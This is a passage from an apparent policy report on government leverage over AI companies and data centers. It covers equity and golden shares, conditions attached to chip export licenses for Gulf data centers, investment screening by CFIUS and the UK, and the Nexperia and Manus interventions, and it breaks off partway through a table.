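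Her objection fits U.S. Steel much better, because that golden share has no expiry date and exists solely to give the government control. There is also little sign that a change of party would lead the government to sell the wider portfolio. DeHaven quotes Daleep Singh, a former Biden adviser, who said of industrial policy that "It's here to stay", and some congressional Republicans have tried to write equity stakes into law, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

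The administration argues that taxpayers should profit when they subsidize a company, and that the country needs to protect industries on which its security depends. *America Incorporated* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes a worldview in which a subsidy is inefficient if the government gets no share of the upside. The Intel deal supports the financial argument. The government turned grants it already owed into shares that multiplied in value, although Intel's other shareholders bore the dilution. The security argument is harder to judge from a share price. If the aim was to get factories built, the milestones that the government gave up addressed it more directly than the shares do.

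### Proposed stakes in AI developers

The idea of public shares in AI developers came partly from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz, and in April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay returns to American households. In June Trump confirmed that officials were discussing the idea and spoke of "pieces" of the companies going to the public, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. OpenAI would donate its shares, and Altman has urged other AI companies to do the same. By early July OpenAI had reportedly suggested a 5 percent stake, though Hof (2026), in *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail*, doubted that the deal would happen.

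According to the Hoover Institution, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require a one-time transfer of a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies to a federal fund, which would hold voting shares and board seats. The bill also covers other companies in the AI supply chain, including chipmakers.

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) approaches these plans by asking which forms of ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. The table applies both questions to the American arrangements and proposals.

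| Arrangement | Public share of the gains | Public say over the company | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | 9.9 percent at signing | Small: votes mostly promised to the board, no board seat | Agreed and completed |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | Vetoes and one director | Agreed and in use |
| OpenAI donation | Reportedly 5 percent | Unclear | Discussed |
| Sanders bill | 50 percent | Voting shares and board seats | Introduced in Congress |
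| Small non-voting stakes or warrants | Depends on size | None from the shares | Suggested by commentators |

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that the government take non-voting stakes in developers that benefit from public compute, contracts, energy support or chip access. These stakes would spread the gains but leave any oversight to contracts and regulation. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* opposes even minority stakes, arguing that government ownership of important technology companies reliably brings stagnation and cronyism. It uses "golden share" for partial equity stakes in general, which obscures the difference between the government's equity stake in Intel and its veto rights over U.S. Steel.

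The size of a government stake affects both dilution and control. If a developer issues new shares to the government, it must increase its share count by about 5.3 percent to create a 5 percent stake. For a 50 percent stake, it must double the count, which halves everyone else's portion. With half of the votes, the government could block any ordinary proposal and, at normal turnout, win almost every vote, but with 5 percent it could do neither. At OpenAI, a 5 percent stake might not even give the government a useful vote on directors, because the company's 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit foundation the right to appoint them.

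Supporters of public ownership think today's government shareholdings play too limited a role. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) shares Sanders's fear that AI is concentrating wealth and power, but prefers a different remedy.

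Any sizable stake would also give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. If the government had owned half of Anthropic in June 2026, its export control directive would have cut the revenue of its own investment, so it might have hesitated to issue the directive. It might also act more readily against a developer in which it owned no shares. An independent fund could keep the shares away from the officials who license models, but Congress would have to decide who votes those shares and whether the president can dismiss that person.

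## Chip export licenses as conditions on data centers abroad

The United States has leverage over data centers abroad, even where it owns neither the land nor the company, because American firms design most of the best AI chips. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign place or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, grants licenses for advanced chips and can attach conditions to them. A data center that wants to expand needs another license, and the bureau can then check whether it met the earlier conditions.

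### From the application to the next shipment

The applicant for the license is normally the exporter, which may be a chip maker, a server manufacturer or an American cloud company sending equipment to its own site abroad. The application names the end users and the company that will receive the chips. The bureau usually consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy before it decides.

An approval can cap the number of chips and set conditions on the data center. The U.S. Department of Commerce has announced these conditions only in outline for the Gulf states. Its November 2026 deal with Qatar covers physical and remote access to the chips, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal also includes know-your-customer requirements, which oblige an operator to identify its customers. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes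 Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) favors publicizing the requirements for earlier Gulf approvals.

A government negotiating for chips can learn more from a rule on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that applicants must certify that enough chips remain available in the United States, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and show that they have safeguards on customers and remote access.

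US rules still apply to a controlled chip after delivery. Its owner may need permission to send it to another country or to transfer it to another company in the same country. The recipient reports to the bureau, which monitors compliance.

Large deals supply chips in stages. The Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, so an early breach would put most of the supply at risk. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend or revoke a license without notice, and it can refuse the next one. It can also put a company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to send the company most American technology. Unlike a landlord or a lender, the bureau can act without proving a loss or going to court.

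### Stargate UAE

The largest test of this system is in the United Arab Emirates, where the leading AI company is G42, a state-backed firm in Abu Dhabi. Washington had restricted exports of advanced technology to the country because of its close ties to China, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*.

According to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. The announcement revealed few of the terms. The agreement made Microsoft a guarantor of sorts, because Microsoft could withdraw its cloud services if G42 broke its promises. Microsoft also had good reason to watch G42, since it needed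 export licenses itself. But the assurances did not authorize any chip exports.

The two governments went further in May 2025 with a partnership for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reported that G42 would lead a consortium with American partners and that work had begun on a first data center of 1 gigawatt. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing this data center, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners announced that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so the Emirati side would control the buildings while American companies ran the computers. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center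 takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the campus.

The partnership left open who would get chips. The plan gave G42 direct access to roughly a fifth of them, but in July 2025 American officials discussed cutting off that access, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by a reader on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Commerce approved G42's first purchases under the partnership in November 2025, six months after the ceremony. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* set the limit at the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips.

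G42's 35,000 chips were not enough to use even the first phase's 200 megawatts. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 68 megawatts, while 200 megawatts would supply roughly 100,000 chips. The American operators could bring their own chips, but they also needed the US government's approval.

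The National reported in December 2025 that the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The first chips had arrived by about May, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as expected to operate during 2026, so anyone relying on this capacity has reason to ask for proof that it is running.

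In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House in May 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per megawatt for Abilene, matching Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt would cost about $38 billion, and matching the whole campus about $190 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE has reaffirmed the commitment but gives no amount or deadline. The US government can still slow chip approvals if the UAE does not invest.

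### A list of approved names

In July 2026 the bureau replaced individual licenses for some recipients in the UAE with a list of approved names. Press reports called this license-free access. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputes this description because the rule widens exceptions to licensing and still requires the bureau to approve each recipient by name. Both descriptions are partly right, since an approved company no longer needs a license for each purchase of AI chips, but anyone else in the UAE does.

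The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Emirati government agencies as eligible, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI also qualify, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not listed, although it could apply or probably rent capacity from Amazon or Google. The bureau also intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

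G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list only until April 6, 2027, unless the bureau gives further notice. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on it, but the rule does not define that phrase. Moving a headquarters and transferring a majority of the shares would be very different concessions, so G42 would want a written answer before it did either. A license condition about chips has thus become a demand about the buyer's nationality. If G42 became a U.S. company, the U.S. government could give it orders directly as well as refuse it chips.

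Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The bureau issued the rule without the usual public notice and comment, and could presumably remove a company the same way. Being on the list is more convenient for an operator than applying for licenses repeatedly. Officials have fewer routine occasions to check on the site, but they could stop all future shipments at once by removing the company from the list.

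### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025. Both approvals depended on what Commerce called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that the bureau was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements, so it had announced the approvals before settling how the companies would comply. The July 2026 rule did not put Humain on an approved list, so Humain has less assurance of future supply than G42. Unlike G42, however, it faces no deadline to become an American company.

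The Qatar deal gives priority to American operators. Of the 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that US companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company. The whole allocation would need about 580 megawatts, based on TrendForce's estimate for GB300 servers. Qatar will host a large industry, but American companies will decide which customers use most of its computing capacity.

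### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could obtain a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere. Companies from most other countries could get a narrower authorization, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

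The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule. Holland & Knight (2026) concluded that the office's decision added to the confusion but probably had little practical effect, because the office cannot force the bureau to enforce a rule.

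Before that decision, officials had drafted another global rule but withdrew it in March 2026. Republic World (2026) quoted a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. Earlier that month, Commerce had said it was discussing how to formalize its approach to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

A separate program promotes exports. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program (Executive Order 14320). Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and selected packages can receive diplomatic help and federal financing. The packages must still comply with export controls, so selection does not guarantee a license. A host country that accepts a full package depends on American companies for more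 than chips, so the US government has more it can withhold.

The bureau finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the bureau removed the Biden-era control on model weights but kept the provision that extends US control to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, regardless of destination. Without that provision, the bureau would have much less power over chips made in Taiwan. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic had already shown that it could restrict a model without the control on weights.

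The interim rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It exempts sales to qualifying recipients with American headquarters or an American parent, though exporters have to report those sales. The UAE list and the Qatar deal favor American operators too. This preference has become the most consistent feature of the policy since the Diffusion Rule, and it encourages a country that wants chips quickly to let an American company run its data centers.

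### Who can refuse what

The US government is only one of several parties that can block a data center abroad. The table uses Stargate UAE as an example. OpenAI appears twice because it is both an operator and a model developer.

| Party | What it can refuse | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | New chips, and permission to resell them or move them elsewhere | Enter the site or remove the chips already there |
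| Host state (UAE) | Land, power, permits, entry for inspectors, and investment in the United States | Obtain more American chips or make a foreign developer supply its model |
| Chip maker (Nvidia) | Sales, repairs, spare parts and software updates, subject to its contracts | Supply a buyer that Washington has refused |
| Operators (OpenAI and Oracle) | Service to a particular customer | Expand without chips from Washington and power from the host |
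| Model developer (OpenAI) | To put its weights on the site or serve customers from there | Stop the site from running another developer's model on chips it does not control |

Khazna, as the site's developer, can also bargain over the building, subject to its contracts with the operators.

Washington has the most power over whether data centers in the UAE can expand, while the Emirati government has more control over what is already in the country. In a serious dispute, the Emirati authorities could occupy the buildings and keep the chips. They would find it harder to keep the operators' staff and the most advanced closed models, because OpenAI and Oracle are American companies and Washington can give them orders. OpenAI could partly protect its model weights by encrypting them and holding the keys outside the UAE, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

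Nvidia earns money by selling chips, so its commercial interest often conflicts with the US government's interests. The company is useful to the government mainly as a source of information, because it knows what it shipped and which customers ask for repairs.

### Chips already delivered

The Bureau of Industry and Security has so far mostly allowed chips that reached the wrong owners to keep running. In May 2026 it confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent in China need a license for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. But its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing chips they already hold. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) interprets this as covering chips that may have arrived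 without a valid license.

The permission lasts "until further notice", so the bureau could withdraw it. US export law already forbids people to service a controlled item they know was exported illegally. Enforcing that ban would degrade a data center over months or years, as parts failed and software went unpatched. Its operator could slow the decline by taking parts from some servers to repair others.

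The November rule also relies on control over future chip supply. Data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This may not do much to deter a company that already has all the chips it wants.

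The threat to withhold further chips is serious for Stargate UAE because its first 200 megawatts are only 4 percent of the planned campus, so almost all the chips have yet to arrive. Washington's leverage will weaken as the campus fills up and recover somewhat when the chips need replacing. A host state can prepare by stockpiling spare parts, buying Chinese chips for less demanding work, or asking Washington to commit to deliveries over several years. The delivery commitment is probably the most valuable, but Washington should be reluctant to give it without a clear right to suspend deliveries after a breach.

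The threat is also harder to use because cutting off the campus would deprive OpenAI and Oracle of capacity, and the United States could lose the matching investment. The July 2026 rule cites the UAE's military partnership and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as reasons for better treatment. Punishing G42 would hurt the United States much more than punishing a small reseller in Malaysia. The threat is most credible for a limited response, such as delaying one shipment until the operator removes a customer.

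### Diversion and inspection

A Chinese company can benefit from controlled chips without bringing them into China. A subsidiary abroad might buy them, and Quartz (2026) reports that this concern about Chinese AI companies' operations in countries like Malaysia prompted the May guidance. A Chinese company could also rent time on chips that someone else owned, which US export controls largely did not cover until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export.

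The November rule closes part of this gap. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, a very small part of a campus like Stargate UAE. The rule counts data centers networked to work as one together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. It also applies if a data center starts providing that much computing to such companies after the chips arrive, even if the chips' current holder was not party to the original sale.

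Smuggling also remains a problem. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. It also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries that the rule newly covers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, during which Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. He has since returned, according to *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (Morningstar, 2026). The reports do not establish how many chips reached China, and they do not implicate the UAE.

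The scandal also raised doubts about the Commerce Department, which enforces the licenses. *TIMELINE*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses Lutnick's department of mishandling the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce, announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. A foreign government that negotiates only with Commerce may therefore be talking to officials who cannot make the final decision.

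There is little public evidence about inspections. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities, and Commerce has promised continuous monitoring in Qatar. But the Gulf deal announcements do not give the number or results of site visits, or any penalties for a breach. Counting chips would detect missing hardware, but an inspector would need customer records and server logs to find out who was using the chips remotely. The UAE or Qatar could refuse entry to the building, and the operator could withhold the logs, so an agreement should require access to both before the first chips arrive.

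## Vetoes over sales, owners and managers

The US government can use chip licenses to influence which chips go into data centers abroad. Governments can also influence who owns a data center or an AI company through investment screening, in which officials review a purchase for national security risks and then approve it, attach conditions or block it. They can do this without owning shares in the company or having a contract with it.

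### How a review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury Department, screens foreign purchases for the US government. Its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy. It can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to technical secrets. Some foreign purchases and leases of land near military bases are also subject to its review.

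Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but investors must file for some deals, mainly those that involve critical technologies or a foreign government's stake in the buyer. CFIUS uses US export control lists to define critical technologies, so the end of the export control on model weights in November 2026 probably removed one reason a foreign investor in a frontier developer might have to file. The committee can still review such a deal on its own initiative.

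A full filing, called a notice, starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can follow this with an investigation of up to 45 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, add 15 more. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. The process should take at most 120 days once CFIUS accepts the notice, but companies often need longer to negotiate, so they withdraw the notice and file again. In 2025 they withdrew 61 of 207 notices and refiled 51. The deadlines are also paused when Congress fails to fund the government, as happened for six weeks that autumn. For simpler deals, companies can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days.

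Skipping a voluntary filing saves a company time but is risky because, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out, the committee's power to review the deal never expires. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment that Suirui had bought five years earlier. Approval normally protects a deal from a second review, unless the companies misled the committee or broke a condition.

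Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British as well as foreign buyers, and covers purchases of companies and of assets such as land or source code. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. It cannot complete the purchase until the government clears it, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*, and a purchase completed without clearance is legally void. Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment, which takes up to 30 working days and can run for 45 more. They can generally call in a deal that was not notified up to five years after completion. Planned reforms would require fewer filings for AI companies and more for data centers, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

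Both governments can issue interim orders during a review, for example to keep the buyer out of the company's computer systems. At an AI developer, such an order may matter more than the final decision, because a buyer that copied the model weights in its first week could keep them even if the government later canceled the sale.

If conditions cannot remove the risk, the US president can prohibit a deal or order the buyer to sell. A British minister can do the same with a final order, a binding decision that imposes conditions on a purchase, blocks it or unwinds it. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chip maker, to sell at least 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory. Nexperia had taken full ownership 16 months earlier, before the act was in force.

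Companies have limited protection in American courts, which cannot review the president's security finding but can require a fair procedure. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it.

### Inside a national security agreement

CFIUS often approves a risky deal with conditions, which it usually sets out in a national security agreement with the companies. The agreements are confidential, but the committee's annual report for 2025 lists the conditions it used.

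Many of the conditions concern who runs the company. The government may approve a director, a board observer or a security officer, and it may bar certain people from certain jobs. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares, but other people, normally American citizens approved by the government, vote them. A voting trust gives trustees legal title to the shares as well as the votes. Either arrangement can leave a foreign company with the profits of an AI developer but almost no influence over its research.

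Access limits restrict what the foreign owner can see. They can require the company to use separate computer networks, get advance approval for foreign visitors, and locate its equipment and operations in the United States. They can also limit transfers of intellectual property and require the government's consent before the company moves its data storage. For a frontier developer, the most valuable limit would name the people who may access the model weights and training code. A lawyer for the government should also ask for control over remote access, since an engineer abroad could log in without entering the data center.

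Some conditions protect the government as a customer. A company may have to guarantee supply for a set period, consult officials before certain business decisions, and grant the government rights if the company leaves a line of business. A similar condition on an AI developer could stop a new foreign owner from abruptly withdrawing a model that an intelligence agency relied on.

The government enforces these terms through periodic reports, inspections, and outside monitors and auditors. The company normally pays the monitor, so the agreement should let the government approve the choice and should require disclosure of conflicts of interest. The maximum penalty for a breach is at least $5 million and can be as high as the value of the deal. CFIUS can also reopen its review, which is the greater threat to an owner that has already paid for the company.

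Enforcement has been limited. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year, a rate of about one visit per agreement every six years. CFIUS also issued two formal findings of noncompliance in 2025, both for failure to make a mandatory filing. In 2024 the agencies made 79 visits and CFIUS imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

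### How often governments intervene

Both governments allow the great majority of deals. The table compares the latest official figures, which cover calendar year 2025 for the United States and the year to March 2026 for the United Kingdom.

| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 | 1,324 |
| Closer examination | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins |
| Approved with conditions | 15 | 8 |
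| Prohibited | 2 | 1 |

The American figures understate the committee's influence. Companies abandoned seven more deals after the committee found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions they would not accept. The table also omits one agreement, reached after a new review of a deal that had been filed in 2024 and prohibited in early 2025. That description fits Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which also produced the golden share.

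Conditions may become less common. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes their recent decline partly to gaps in government funding, but says it is consistent with the Trump administration's wish to speed up investment. The administration also has a policy of favoring conditions that a company can complete by a set date over open-ended ones. An AI developer's models and staff change every few months, so a condition with an early end date would protect the government much less than continuing supervision.

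Britain's final orders fell from 17 to nine in a year when notifications rose by about 15 percent, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Dechert suggests that the government may be becoming more selective. Most filings concern defense companies, so the totals are weak evidence of how ministers would treat the sale of a leading AI developer. But Britain must publish a notice of every final order, even one that only imposes conditions, so outsiders can at least learn that ministers intervened. CFIUS, by contrast, publishes only anonymous statistics about its agreements.

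CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. British officials called in six unreported deals, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*.

### Nexperia: a veto, a court and a split company

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics at plants in several countries. It belongs to Wingtech, a Shanghai-listed company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Nexperia is one of the clearest recent examples of how a government can gain control over a company it does not own, although it does not make AI chips.

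On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. For up to a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It needed the government's consent for decisions such as moving parts of the business and dismissing executives (Mishra, 2025, *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute*). The minister could block or reverse any decision that might harm the company, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of its products, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production could continue, and the state did not take shares or appoint a manager.

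The government accused the chief executive of improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Karremans later told parliament that without the order Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have left Europe. The United States had also just extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on that list, so Nexperia faced losing access to American technology. But the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs denied that the minister had acted on any other country's instructions.

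Zhang lost his job through a court case brought by some of Nexperia's own directors. They applied to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears disputes about how companies are run. In October it suspended him, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that this was not expropriation. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. It kept one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

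China responded by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. A single plant in Dongguan had accounted for about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to the head of its Chinese business, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers faced shortages within weeks. After the United States and China reached a trade deal in which China promised to let the exports resume, Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after it took effect. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill.

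The court's measures remained in place after the order was suspended, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber confirmed the measures and ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement. It found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached, and that the company had stopped honoring agreements with the economy ministry. It said the minister's order had played no part in its decision.

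By then Nexperia was splitting in two. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, which found other suppliers and resumed production. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Nexperia's 2025 revenue was steady at $2.04 billion, but the company booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

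The dispute has since moved to courts in both countries. Wingtech is suing in China for 8 billion yuan, and a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). In Amsterdam, Nexperia is suing its parent company and three other defendants for $2 billion, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

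On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million in total. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for long-term solutions. They are now asking whether investors want a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech accuses them of planning an expropriation that would leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority of the rest. The officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

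Wingtech owns Nexperia, an administrator holds most of its votes, a temporary director makes the final decisions in Nijmegen, and Wingtech and the local managers run the Chinese plants. The Dutch measures worked where Dutch institutions could enforce them, so the minister could stop executives from moving a European production line but could not make a plant in Dongguan ship chips.

The court's measures have also lasted much longer than the minister's order. China could bargain with a minister who had political reasons to end the shortage, but the Dutch government insisted that the court proceedings were outside its control. Control through a court is therefore more durable, but less predictable for a government that wants a particular result.

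It is too early to judge whether the intervention did more good than harm. It may have kept important production in Europe, but the main evidence that it was about to leave comes from the minister who intervened, and the court's investigators may still disagree. An AI company with staff and data centers in several countries could split in the same way. Each side might then have a complete copy of the model weights, so neither would need the other's factories to keep running the model.

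### Manus: a finished deal that China reversed

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as web research and report writing with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022. After an American venture capital firm led a $75 million investment in 2025, Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

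Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly after Meta announced its deal to buy Manus. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In spring 2026 China blocked the purchase on national security grounds. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reported that the order to unwind it came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency.

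News reports generally do not name the law that the commission applied. The most likely basis is China's foreign investment security review, which the commission runs jointly with the commerce ministry under rules from 2021. Those rules cover both direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and China's Foreign Investment Law makes the review's decisions final. If this was the basis, the commission treated a Singapore company as subject to Chinese review because its founders had built the technology in China.

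*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June 2026. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had created since the purchase. The founders were back in charge by September, but the company's future ownership was still unclear. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentions talks about the Chinese technology company Tencent becoming its largest shareholder.

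China could not enforce the order at Meta's offices in California, but it had informal leverage. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and the founders presumably still had ties to China. A buyer without business ties to China might have refused to comply. The export controls on AI technology that China proposed in October 2026 may give it a more direct tool.

Unwinding a deal can return shares and separate computer systems, but Meta's engineers had about five months to learn how Manus worked, and no order can erase that knowledge. A government that cares mainly about technology therefore needs to act before the buyer gets access. Anyone negotiating a purchase can take the precaution of listing every country with a plausible claim to review it, including those the company has left. The contract can then delay the transfer of code until the reviews end and specify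 who bears the loss if a government cancels the deal.

### Changes that no sale triggers

Investment screening has a large gap because an AI developer can become much more dangerous, or much less useful to the government, without selling anything. The table shows which events at a developer would allow its home government to open a review.

| Event | CFIUS (US developer) | UK act (British developer) |
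|---|---|---|
| A foreign company buys the developer | Yes | Yes |
| A domestic company buys it | No | Yes |
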